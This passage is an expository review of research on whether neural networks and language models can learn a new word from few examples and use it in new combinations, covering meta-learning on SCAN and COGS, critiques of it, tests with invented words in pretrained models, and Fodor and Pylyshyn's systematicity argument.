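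The most accurate of ten trained networks answered every query in the test language correctly when it gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni chose that network by how well it predicted the correct answers in this same test, so the average over all ten, 92.9% (reported in the paper's supplement), is fairer. When that network instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% that people scored.

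The same Transformer scored 0% in all ten runs when Lake and Baroni trained it only on the 14 examples. Training it first on all the other languages, but without study examples in the input, did not improve its accuracy. The network therefore needed the meanings of the current language in its input when it answered.

### SCAN and COGS

For the standard tests, Lake and Baroni created episodes by reshuffling words and outputs in the existing training data. The table compares the results with those of a Transformer trained in the ordinary way, averaged over five runs.

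| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Meta-learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, 18 kinds that depend on one word | 93.92 | 99.13 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | not given | 0 |
| COGS, three kinds with new sentence structures | not given | 0 |

The ordinary Transformer scored 94% on COGS, far above the 41% that Kim and Linzen's Transformer averaged on these 18 kinds in 2020 with one exposure example. This is probably in part because Lake and Baroni trained theirs for 300 passes through the data. On COGS, one example of a new noun or verb was therefore nearly enough even without meta-learning.

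For COGS, the researchers listed classes of words, such as 406 common nouns and 103 names, and reshuffled words only within each class. These lists determined the network's training data, whereas similar lists determine the design of networks with interchangeable verbs. Lake and Baroni did not tell the network which output symbol belonged to which word.

### Whether "jump" is still a new word

In the SCAN test, the network receives ten study examples, one of which always pairs "jump" with the answer JUMP. The other nine come from the usual training data, in which "jump" never appears in combination. Measured by the number of exposure examples, this is still one-shot learning.

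But the reshuffling had made both the word and the action familiar. When "jump" replaced "walk" in an episode, the network saw "jump" with "twice" and "around left". When the action JUMP replaced another action, the network wrote JUMP in long answers. If every reshuffle is equally likely, "jump" replaces one of the other three verbs and also means JUMP in one scrambled episode out of twelve. The network had therefore directly practiced answering "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, among many other answers.

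Meta-learning therefore removes the obstacle that an unfamiliar action posed in 2018, much as the synonym experiments did. The network still has to connect a familiar word with a familiar action from one example, and it does this almost perfectly. This is a real ability, because no fixed meaning for "jump" would have worked during training. Lake's harder version shows it most clearly, because "jump" was never paired with JUMP before the test.

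A word that never occurred in training poses a different problem. Lake describes the 2019 network's use of variables as limited because every possible input and output symbol must already have appeared in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their Transformer cannot produce new symbols either, though they suggest a mechanism for copying symbols from the study examples could help.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) regard this as a serious restriction. They contrast the method with an older kind of meta-learning that searches for good starting weights and then continues training on each new task. A network trained that way can receive an embedding for a new word and adjust it. They suggest that Lake and Baroni's procedure is better described as pretraining on one large task.

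### New queries in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the most accurate of the networks that Lake and Baroni had released, whose training included no mistakes added to imitate human ones. They kept the test language and its 14 study examples, generated 100 random query patterns, and ran each pattern under every possible assignment of words to colours.

The network got 51 patterns right under every assignment of words to colours. It got 24 right under some assignments and wrong under others, and 25 wrong under all. Which word stands for which colour should not matter to a language learner, so the 24 mixed results are especially hard to reconcile with the network following a rule.

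The researchers examined one mixed pattern, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", for which the correct answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. Across 4,320 assignments, the network gave the equivalent of this answer 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, in which "blicket" acts on a whole phrase, and the remaining 30% fitted no grouping.

Goodale and Mascarenhas stress how similar this query is to Lake and Baroni's "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network answered correctly. But the older query is much easier, because its answer is six yellow circles, which the network cannot put in the wrong order. Lake and Baroni also tested harder queries, such as "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", so the high scores on their test did not come from the easy query alone.

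The network answered the new pattern correctly in 16% of cases when the word for yellow was the one that had appeared only alone, compared with 62% when it was the word for green. Lake suggested in private correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy from 46% to 64%, but accuracy was still only 41% for yellow, compared with 76% for red. Training had paired words and colours at random, so the weakness on yellow may be specific to this one trained network, and another run might give lower accuracy on a different colour.

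### A word whose meaning must be inferred from sentences

"Zup" and "jump" come with a study example that gives their meaning directly, but in ordinary life people often have to infer a word's meaning from sentences that contain it. Willkomm and colleagues tested this kind of inference by removing the study example that showed a colour word on its own. The network then had to infer the word's meaning from the remaining study examples, at least two of which contained it.

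Suppose the study examples include "lug" → blue, "lug fep" → blue, blue, blue, and "dax fep" → red, red, red. The network never sees "dax" alone, but the examples imply that it means red. Willkomm and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes of this kind and tested five networks: a Transformer and an LSTM they had trained, and three Transformers released by Lake and Baroni. All five recovered the missing meaning in every episode.

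They then gave the hidden word a meaning of two colours. For example, if "dax" means "blue, yellow", then "dax fep" becomes "blue, yellow, blue, yellow, blue, yellow". The networks never recovered such a meaning. They always answered with a single colour, whether the hidden meaning had two, four or six colours.

An inability to make sense of the study examples does not seem to fully explain why the networks gave one colour for the word. The Transformer that Willkomm and colleagues had trained reproduced only 79% of the study examples that contained the word, even though the answers were in its input. But in 328 of the 1,000 episodes it reproduced all 14 study examples correctly, and in every one of those episodes it still gave one colour for the word itself. The networks also answered with one colour when a study example stated the two-colour meaning outright.

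In all 100,000 training languages, each colour word stood for exactly one colour, so the networks learned to treat every colour word this way, even when the study examples contradicted it. The failure resembles the one in the original "jump" test, where every training example fitted a rule that JUMP never appears in a longer answer. Meta-learning removed that wrong rule by varying which words went with which actions, but it did not vary how many colours a word could stand for.

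People can give up the assumption that each word has one output. In three questions from Lake and Baroni's follow-up experiment, the study examples gave one word two or three circles. People nearly always kept the circles in the order of the words, while the network trained on both of the earlier human tasks did so in 66.7% of its answers. Lake and Baroni concluded that people can handle new kinds of mapping flexibly and that the network does poorly on kinds that were not in its training. Another network, trained on people's answers to these questions, matched people almost exactly. No one has tested people on Willkomm and colleagues' version, which leaves the two-colour meaning unstated.

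### How many examples a modifier needs

Willkomm and colleagues' Transformer got 95.2% of queries right in the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking their networks. Changing the number of colour words from two to six made little difference to accuracy. Adding modifiers lowered it, partly because the 14 study examples then had to cover more rules. With three modifiers in the language, the result for queries that applied a single rule depended on how often the study examples showed that rule:

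| Study examples that show the rule | Accuracy (%) | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 92 |
| 2 or more | 89 | 3,847 |

One example was thus enough for about three-quarters of these queries. The first two figures are rough because they come from so few cases.

A larger set of study examples did not reliably help. The Transformer had trained with 14, and when Willkomm and colleagues gave it 40, its accuracy on new queries fell to 2%. It could no longer copy most of the answers in its input. Transformers trained with other numbers of study examples also did best when tested with a similar number. The problem depends on how a network takes in the examples, because the LSTM, which also had a separate memory, kept an accuracy of 80% to 83% with 14 to 40 examples.

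The networks handled some new rules easily. Lake and Baroni found 26 rules that had never occurred in training, each producing eight colours from two words. Their three best networks applied these rules correctly more than 99% of the time. Willkomm and colleagues paired a familiar kind of modifier with 19 seven-colour patterns it had never been paired with in training. Their Transformer scored 95%, within a point of its score on familiar pairings.

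These rules are new arrangements of parts the network had practised. Willkomm and colleagues then changed one basic property of a modifier at a time. They used single colour words so that one study example was enough to define the rule. The table gives their Transformer's results.

| What the modifier does | Study examples reproduced (%) | New queries answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the word before it, as in training | 100 | 94 |
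| Acts on one word before it and one after, as in training | 100 | 95 |
| Comes before the word it acts on | 91 | 45 |
| Acts on three words | 100 | 34 |
| Repeats the first word's colour and ignores the second word | 100 | 31 |
| Gives the word's colour once | 38 | 6 |

In training, a modifier always followed the first word it acted on. When "fep" came first, as in "fep dax", the Transformer usually wrote one colour for each word, as though "fep" were a colour word. The mistakes of this kind that the main version of the method deliberately includes in training cannot be the cause, because the network trained without them gave the same kind of answer even more often.

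The rule in the last row is the simplest, because the modifier changes nothing. But every rule in training had produced at least two colours, and for the simplest queries the Transformers wrote the colour twice in 95% to 99% of cases.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same boundary by changing the meaning of "fep" from "three times" to other numbers. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, the range of rule lengths in training, but not once or nine times. Outside that range, it failed even to copy answers that were in its input. They then trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it was trained on both shorter and longer rules.

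Within the range seen in training, Goodale and Mascarenhas found that accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, and they linked this to how rarely the longer rules occur in training. Willkomm and colleagues tested rules of two to eight colours with single applications and found accuracy above 93% throughout, so rarity seems to matter less than Goodale and Mascarenhas thought. The most likely reason for the difference is that Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original queries, some of which combine "fep" with other modifiers. From six repetitions upwards, some of these combined queries have answers longer than eight colours, the maximum in training.

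Making the training more even did not solve the problem. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network on rules of every length from two to eight in equal shares, it struggled to generalize at all.

### Longer queries and rules in combination

The networks made many more errors on long queries, even though they knew every word and every rule. Willkomm and colleagues lengthened the queries from two words to eight and kept the answers within the practised eight colours, so both stayed within the range of the training data. Their Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%, although both could still reproduce almost all the study examples. At nine words, one more than in training, the Transformer's accuracy dropped to 16.3%, and at ten words or more it was below 1%.

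Applying rules explains only part of the decline. Willkomm and colleagues also gave the Transformer lists of eight colour words with no modifiers, so it only had to write the colours in order. It got 98.8% right when the list repeated a single word but 64.0% when it mixed several. Since 69% of training queries have two to four words, the network had much less practice with lists this long.

The overall score is so high because the checking languages contain few queries that would reveal this. Their queries are about as short as those in training, and 178 of the 200 languages reuse a set of three rule types from some training language, changing only the words and colours. The networks still did poorly on some languages. In one, all five networks averaged only about 40% when the researchers sampled ten answers to each query, and their Transformer often confused the word for "twice" with the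 word for "three times". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that Lake and Baroni's network does not reliably combine what it has learned in several such examples.

The most striking failure involves two simple rules. One reverses the phrases on either side of it, as "kiki" does, and the other, called "tufa" here, keeps them in order. The 14 study examples show each rule alone and both ways of combining them in a query with two modifiers. Willkomm and colleagues checked that every language consistent with the examples gives the same answers to the test queries.

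One of these queries has the form "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup". A learner can solve it in two steps:

1. "Dax kiki wif tufa lug" gives green, blue, red, because "wif tufa lug" is green, blue and "kiki" moves it in front of the red.
2. Replacing that part with words for its answer leaves "wif lug dax kiki zup". "Kiki" then moves the yellow to the front, which gives yellow, green, blue, red.

The Transformer got the first step right in all 5,000 cases and the second in 98.8% when each step was a separate query with the same study examples. It got none of the 5,000 full queries right. In about 80% of them, it reversed all four colours, as if every modifier had been "kiki". It answered queries of the same length perfectly when every modifier was "kiki", so length alone was not the problem.

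When the grouping of the two rules was swapped, accuracy on a similar query was 2.6%, while accuracy on each of its two parts was again at or near 100%. Lake and Baroni's released networks showed the same pattern, including the one trained only on correct answers, so the failure is unlikely to be an accident of how Willkomm and colleagues trained their networks, although they trained each one only once. They do not know how people would do, and people may also find the grouping hard to work out. But a person who has answered both parts can combine the answers on paper, while the network produces each answer separately and cannot use its earlier ones.

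### Which failures Lake and Baroni expected

Lake and Baroni described many of these limits in 2023. They wrote that the method does not automatically handle kinds of generalization the network has not practised. By their account, it works when a new episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from its study examples. They reported that the method failed completely on longer SCAN outputs and new COGS structures. They also noted that nobody had tested it on the full complexity of natural language, and that children do not learn by working through thousands of related artificial grammars.

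This condition covers the two-colour words, the modifiers in unfamiliar positions and the repetition rules outside the range of two to eight. It doesn't cover the mixed results on new queries in the original test language, the decline between two and eight words, or the failure to combine two rules whose parts the network could handle, because those languages, lengths and rule types were all within the training range.

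Neither of the 2026 critiques appears to have a published reply. Irie and Lake give the fullest defence of the approach in an earlier paper, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). They argue that ordinary training gives a network neither a reason to generalize systematically nor a chance to practise it. The "jump" data fit this description, since a network can treat "jump" as a special case without making any errors in training. Under meta-learning, treating a new word this way leads to errors in almost every episode. Irie and Lake consider meta-learning more promising than designing the right assumptions into a network by hand, because the network can find its own way of meeting the goal.

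On this view, the natural way to fix a failure is to give the network more varied practice. This can work for a particular kind of question, as it did for Lake and Baroni's network that learned from people's answers. Willkomm and colleagues object that practising the missing combination would make one more structure familiar but would not enable the network to derive the next one. They cite an abstract spatial reasoning task in which networks had to apply three transformations in a row. Accuracy was 87% when training included demonstrations of two transformations combined, and 21% when it did not.

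## New words in pretrained language models

Pretraining gives a language model practice with far more words than any set of invented languages does, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a test word is new. "Jump" was new to the networks trained on SCAN in 2018, but a model pretrained on a large sample of the web has almost certainly already read it in many combinations.

A one-shot test controls how often a model has seen a word and in which combinations, but pretraining can remove both controls. "Hedgehog" is the subject of a single COGS training sentence, but web text contains many sentences in which it is the object of verbs such as "see", "feed" or "like".

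### How pretraining raised the old scores

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned several pretrained Transformers, mostly versions of Google's T5, on SCAN and COGS. Orhan compared them with networks of the same or nearly the same design that started from random weights.

| Pretraining data | Weights (millions) | "Jump", without → with pretraining (%) | COGS, without → with pretraining (%) |
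|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English web text (T5) | 220 | 0.0 → 93.6 | 32.3 → 83.3 |
| Mostly English web text (T5) | 3,000 | 0.0 → 96.1 | 15.5 → 84.1 |
| Text in 101 languages | 3,000 | 0.0 → 40.0 | 15.5 → 84.6 |
| Mostly program code | 220 | 0.0 → 5.2 | 32.3 → 82.6 |
| German-to-French translation | 74 | 2.9 → 62.7 | 62.7 → 83.4 |
| Protein sequences | 220 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 32.3 → 16.1 |

The COGS scores are close to 85.7%, the ceiling for a model that solves the 18 kinds of generalization that depend on one word but fails the other three.

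Pretraining the translation model on German and French raised its accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 63%, although the model can have learned little about English verbs from those languages. Pretraining must therefore have taught it something more general about handling words. This is evidence that earlier exposure to the test words does not explain all of these gains.

Seeing a word in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in new combinations either. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested two Transformers pretrained on English text, T5 and BART. T5 correctly carried out 95.0% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. BART carried out 0.4% correctly, about the same as a Transformer without pretraining (0.1%).

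### Invented words in place of "hedgehog"

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky measured how much the real words had inflated the scores. They replaced "hedgehog" and the other controlled words with new ones in both the sentences and the logical forms, then trained the smaller T5 on the modified data.

The new words were of two kinds. Some were invented strings of letters, such as "bahufowu", which a check confirmed were absent from T5's pretraining text. A language model splits an unfamiliar string into tokens, short pieces that it already has embeddings for, so it processes "bahufowu" as a new sequence of familiar pieces. The others were new tokens, each with its own embedding that pretraining had not adjusted.

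The table separates two kinds of test. In one, the word has a role it didn't have in training, such as "hedgehog" as an object. In the other, the sentence is new but the word keeps its old role.

| Form of the new word | New role (%) | Old role, new sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real English word | 96 | 97 |
| Invented string of letters | 74 to 80 | 70 to 78 |
| New embedding, random starting values | 37 | 79 |
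| New embedding, average of the existing ones | 7 | 38 |
| Embedding left unused in pretraining | 7 | 40 |

With invented strings, T5 did as well on new roles as on old ones, so nearly all of its drop in performance came from the unfamiliar word itself rather than the new combination. With a random new embedding, however, T5 mostly handled the word in its old role but failed in the new one. It could still write the new symbols, since about 97% of its answers contained at least one.

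The difference probably arose because T5 had learned in pretraining how to process the pieces of "bahufowu" and could copy them into the logical form. It had no such practice with the new embeddings. The poor result for unused embeddings also fits the later finding by Lazić and colleagues that such embeddings move closer together during pretraining.

Pretraining could even lower accuracy in this setup. A small T5 that learned new embeddings scored 75% on the whole COGS test without any pretraining and 28% after the full pretraining on a trillion tokens. Shorter pretraining runs on a different body of text gave 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion, so accuracy didn't fall steadily. The full pretraining clearly hurt accuracy, but these results are only weak evidence that more pretraining is generally worse.

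Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented strings and extended it to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" test. The accuracy of T5 and BART dropped sharply when the words changed, while networks trained from scratch did about as well as before. This is the expected pattern if earlier exposure had helped the pretrained models, because "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally new to a network that starts from random weights. Sun and colleagues didn't replace "jump", so their results don't show how much of T5's 95% came from earlier exposure to that word.

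### Which of the older tests are solved

Pretrained models had largely solved the original "jump" test by 2021, but the test no longer measures how well such models learn a new word. Specialized networks trained from scratch also solved it. A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% across all of SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. It used a library of SCAN patterns at test time, so its score isn't directly comparable to those of networks that learn "jump" from one command.

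Models have also nearly solved the parts of COGS that depend on a single word, at least with real words. Other parts remained difficult for longer. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025), Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compared two COGS tasks, one that models generally manage and one on which no model had yet made any progress. They argue that the gap reflects deep properties of the tasks.

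GPT-4 answered 58% of the queries in the coloured-circle task correctly in 2023, but that result is too old to indicate what current language models can do.

Researchers still test models with the original words. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of further training on four test sets, including COGS and SCAN, which has commands such as "jump twice and turn left". Such experiments can show how well a model learns to translate commands into actions, but experimenters need to use a word the model doesn't know to find out how it learns one.

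### Two ways to give a model a new word

One way is to add an embedding and train it on a few sentences that contain the word. If e is the new embedding, θ stands for the model's existing weights and x₁ to xₖ are the sentences, training looks for the e that makes the sentences most probable, by minimizing

L(e) = −Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | e, θ).

The experimenter can keep the model's existing parameters, θ, fixed or train them too. Keeping them fixed preserves what the model has already learned, as freezing did in Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiment. After training, the model can use the word without being given the training sentences again.

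This method requires access to the model's weights, a choice of starting values for e, and repeated training steps. Its main weakness is that an embedding can make the training sentences probable and still work badly in other sentences. The starting values can also matter a lot. T5 scored 37% on new roles with random starting values and 7% with averaged ones, although it learned every exposure example perfectly in both cases. T5's other weights also changed during that training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding.

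A pretrained model can also learn a new word from example sentences or a definition in its prompt. The model then calculates p(y | x₁, …, xₖ, θ), the probability of a continuation y given the examples x₁, …, xₖ and its unchanged weights θ. Any user can do this, and the model can use the word immediately, but it retains what it has learned only while the examples remain in its input.

What the model learned in pretraining can also interfere with learning a new word from a prompt. The spelling of an invented word can suggest a meaning, and if the word refers to a familiar object, the model has already learned another name for it. The model may also have had little practice at working out a word's meaning from a few sentences, but further training can provide that practice.

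### Practising on thousands of new words

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called Minnow to give language models this practice. They took ordinary sentences that share an uncommon word and replaced that word with a placeholder. If the word is "ski", one sentence might become "Susie learned to [new-token] last winter". Five such sentences, one after another, form an episode.

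The model is trained to predict each next token, and to predict the fifth sentence well, it has to use information from the first four about the missing word. Every episode has a different word but the same placeholder, so the model can't store a meaning in the placeholder's embedding. It has to infer the meaning anew in each episode, much like Lake and Baroni's network with its changing languages. Unlike their method, Minnow uses real sentences, with no separate questions and answers.

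Wang and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on two datasets. One contained 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, with 7,790 words to learn by this method. The other, BabyLM, mixed such speech with children's books, adult conversation and Wikipedia articles, and contained 7.8 million tokens, with 15,821 words to learn. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so each dataset is comparable to a year of a child's input.

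In the main test, the model had to match a sentence to one of four new words. Each word came with four study sentences, and the model chose the word whose study sentences made the test sentence most probable. Guessing would score 25%. The small networks scored 72% on child-directed speech and 77% on BabyLM. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has about 80 to 90 times as many weights and was trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% when the researchers wrote "dax" for the new word.

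| Text and number of study sentences | Small network trained with Minnow (%) | Llama-3 8B, word written as "dax" (%) | Llama-3 8B, word deleted (%) | Llama-3 8B with a trained placeholder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children, 4 | 72.3 | 71.1 | 58.3 | 79.1 |
| Speech to children, 9 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 84.9 |
| BabyLM, 4 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 86.5 |

The column with the word deleted shows how much of the other scores could come from context alone. Four sentences about snow and mountains make another sentence about snow more probable, whatever the missing word means. On BabyLM, Llama-3 got 70% right from such clues, and adding the word improved its score by only eight points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test a relatively weak measure of word learning.

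Going from four study sentences to nine raised accuracy by three to six points for the models that had access to the word, but by eight points for the same control model, which didn't. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra sentences making the topic clearer. The comparison is a little uneven because the nine-sentence test includes only words with at least ten sentences.

Another experiment removed clues that came from the topic. The model was given one study sentence for each of two new words from different grammatical classes, such as "A [new-token] needs two people" for a noun and "She [new-token] at the group" for a verb. It then had to select the word that belonged in an unrelated sentence. One example had to reveal each word's class, as in the "jump" test.

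Llama-3 was right 64% of the time with "dax", compared with 50% for guessing. It favoured one answer in some comparisons. For instance, when choosing between a noun and a verb, it was right in 99% of the sentences that needed the verb but only 43% of those that needed the noun.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3 with Minnow, changing only the weights for two tokens, the placeholder and the marker that separates sentences. Accuracy on grammatical class rose to 83%. Since the other weights stayed the same, Llama-3 must already have had most of the ability to learn a word's class from one sentence. The 64% it scored with "dax" in a plain list of sentences therefore understates what it could do.

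The adjusted model could also write a definition of a word from a single sentence. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and, to the seller's disappointment, calls it a "swiz". The model defined the missing word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", while the dictionary defines it as "a deception or trick". The model's definition captures the main idea but leaves out the intention to deceive.

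Llama-3's pretraining data may have included the original sentences used in these tests, so the model could have recalled the word behind the placeholder. The small networks don't have this problem, because Wang and colleagues kept the test words out of their training text. The small networks' scores are therefore better evidence that a network can learn how to learn words from an amount of text that a child might hear.

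### Nonsense words for directions

A model may also have to use a new word in a calculation. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which each sentence gives the position of one thing relative to another. The model has to work out which of eight directions one thing lies in from another. The number of sentences it has to combine determines the number of steps.

In one version, McPheat and colleagues replaced the direction words with nonsense words. The prompt contained five example stories, each written first with the nonsense words and then in English, with a note that the two were equivalent. It gave no direct translations, so the model had to work out the meanings by comparing the two versions. The five stories have 26 sentences in total, or about three for each direction.

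| Steps | GPT-4o, English (%) | GPT-4o, nonsense (%) | o4-mini, English (%) | o4-mini, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

The one-step stories give the clearest measure of word learning, because both models answered nearly all of them correctly in English. With nonsense words, accuracy fell by 62 points for GPT-4o and 48 for o4-mini. On stories with two or more steps, GPT-4o scored close to what guessing would give, which is about 12.5% if the eight directions were equally common. O4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, stayed well above that level.

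The further decline with more steps is partly a separate problem, since it also occurs in English. McPheat and colleagues reduced it by having GPT-4o translate English stories into logical facts and a solver program work out the answer, which raised accuracy at ten steps from 21% to about 90%. They used English words, so their result doesn't show whether the method would also help with nonsense words.

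Invented names for the things in the stories made little difference to either model, because a model only has to recognize such a name when it comes up again, not know what it means. A direction word, however, determines the answer, so the model has to work out what it means before it can take the first step. "Hedgehog" and "cautiously" differed in a similar way in the experiments with small networks.

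GPT-4o came out in 2024 and o4-mini in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The scores measure what those two models could do with this kind of prompt.

### Invented nouns, adjectives and verbs

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also did worse with invented words than with familiar ones. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, studied nouns for containers and their contents. English speakers readily use a container's name for its contents, as in "Mary drained the bottle", but the reverse, as in "Mary broke the wine", sounds odd.

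Each passage with an invented noun began with four sentences that established what kind of thing the noun named. In one passage, Jim rinsed the "glempkit", placed it on the stove, corked it and lifted it by the rim, and then sipped it. In the other, he handled the "tropmir" as a substance and then chipped it. Models and people had to choose the more natural passage in each of 60 pairs.

| Model | Familiar nouns (%) | Invented nouns (%) |
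|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretraining only | 80 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow instructions | 74 | 53 |
| People | not given | 94 |

The figures show how often each model chose the passage in which the container stands for its contents. GPT-4o-mini scored highest with familiar nouns but only ten points above chance with invented ones, so a high score on real words is a poor guide to how well a model uses new ones.

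Some of the differences between models may come from how they were scored. For Qwen3-32B and the pretrained Llama, Bonial and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two passages. The other models in the table had to pick an answer, which also tests whether a model can judge its own language. The human figure comes from two native speakers with graduate-level education, who chose the expected passage in 98% and 90% of the pairs.

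Bonial and colleagues also tested whether models avoid word combinations that English speakers avoid. English adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid" rarely come before a noun. People say "the cat that was asleep" rather than "the asleep cat", though "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people also avoided putting invented adjectives of the same form before a noun, even ones they had not seen before.

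The models had to choose between phrases such as "the asneld cat" and "the cat that was asneld". The researchers compared these preferences with those for invented adjectives without the initial "a", such as "blelming". Even the largest models didn't show the human pattern. *Linguistic Productivity* attributes this to a lack of direct evidence, since text shows the combinations people use but not the ones they avoid.

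The results for verbs were similar. Four sentences introduced the verb "brulm" by describing trains and tractors that "brulmed" heavy loads. English usage favours "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" over "Sarah brulmed her sister the document", because verbs such as "pull" and "carry" work that way. Children show this preference with new verbs, but the models did not.

These tests measure whether a learner notices which classes of English words can't enter a combination, sometimes with only the form of the word as a clue. SCAN can't measure this because every verb in it can enter every combination, so a learner that generalizes as widely as possible gets everything right. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) likewise reports that language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of invented words.

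### Korean words newer than the model

Recently coined words are a more natural test, because a model can't have read those coined after its training text ends. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and dated each by its first known use. They asked 21 models to define words from this collection, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. The table shows how often their definitions were fully correct for words that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff.

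| Model | Older words, alone → with a sentence (%) | Newer words, alone → with a sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 → 45 | 7 → 32 |
| GPT-5 | 51 → 71 | 21 → 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65 → 72 | 26 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41 → 62 | 11 → 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 → 70 | 20 → 42 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 35 → 52 | 11 → 31 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11 → 31 | 1 → 15 |

Giving the commercial models one sentence with each newer word nearly tripled their average score. The models scored above zero on the word alone because many Korean coinages combine familiar parts. In multiword terms from institutions, these parts often reveal the meaning, and a sentence added about 13 points. It added 20 or 21 points for the other groups, such as colloquial words. Half of the colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, which leave out parts of the original words.

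The 42% score is hard to judge because one sentence may not contain enough information for a full definition, and the comparison has no human score. The models did far better when they only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. The commercial models averaged 83% on newer words in this task. The models could often tell where a word belonged before they could define it, much like some of the children who heard "chromium".

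In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year. These words had little time to spread before the training text ended, so the models had probably read most of them only a few times. Models seem to learn a word only weakly from a handful of occurrences among the trillions of tokens in pretraining, whereas one occurrence in the prompt is often enough for a usable guess at its meaning.

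Earlier knowledge could also hinder the models. Kim and colleagues asked them how each word had been formed, for example as a compound or an abbreviation. Giving the commercial models the correct definition improved their answers by 11 points for newer words but by only 3 points for older ones. With the definition, these models analysed the newer words slightly better than the older ones.

### New names for things in pictures

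Earlier knowledge mattered more when the new word named something in a picture. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) created pictures of 90 things. A third were familiar, such as a chair; a third combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and a third resembled nothing that exists. Each got an invented name, such as "blomwich" for the chair.

One study tested five models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt contained one picture with its new name and four similar-looking pictures with ordinary captions. The model then had to name an altered version of the newly named picture.

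All five models used the new name least often for familiar things and most often for completely new ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to use the ordinary name instead. This pattern resembles mutual exclusivity, people's reluctance to accept a second name for something. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary name was already so probable that one example couldn't outweigh it.

This is the opposite of the result for synonyms in SCAN, where a familiar meaning helped. When a network reads "jump_0", no other action competes with the familiar one, but a model that sees a chair has to produce the new word instead of one it has often seen with chairs. Whether a familiar meaning helps may therefore depend on whether the learner has to understand the new word or produce it.

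Tür and colleagues also tested how much a picture could change and still fit its new name. They altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for instance by changing its texture, deforming its shape or adding parts. Thirty people and the five models saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. The people gave 2,400 ratings for 800 pairs of pictures.

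For both people and models, changes of shape mattered more than changes of texture. After one example, the models used a new name for a familiar object too rarely, but they also kept applying the name to altered pictures that people no longer accepted.

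## What the results show about systematic generalization

One example of "jump" was not enough for most networks trained on only three other verbs to use the word in new combinations, but it was enough for similar networks trained on a hundred. Researchers disagree about what such results show about a network's ability to use rules. The disagreement goes back to an argument in Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988).

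### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that language abilities come in groups. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know one of these sentences and not the other, but native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and argue from it as follows:

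1. People who can understand one sentence can also understand others built from the same parts.
2. The same is true of thoughts. People who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part contributes about the same meaning to both.
4. The networks of the time did not represent thoughts as arrangements of parts. Their responses depended on associations that training had strengthened.
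5. Such networks therefore cannot explain why these abilities come together, so the mind is not a network of this kind.

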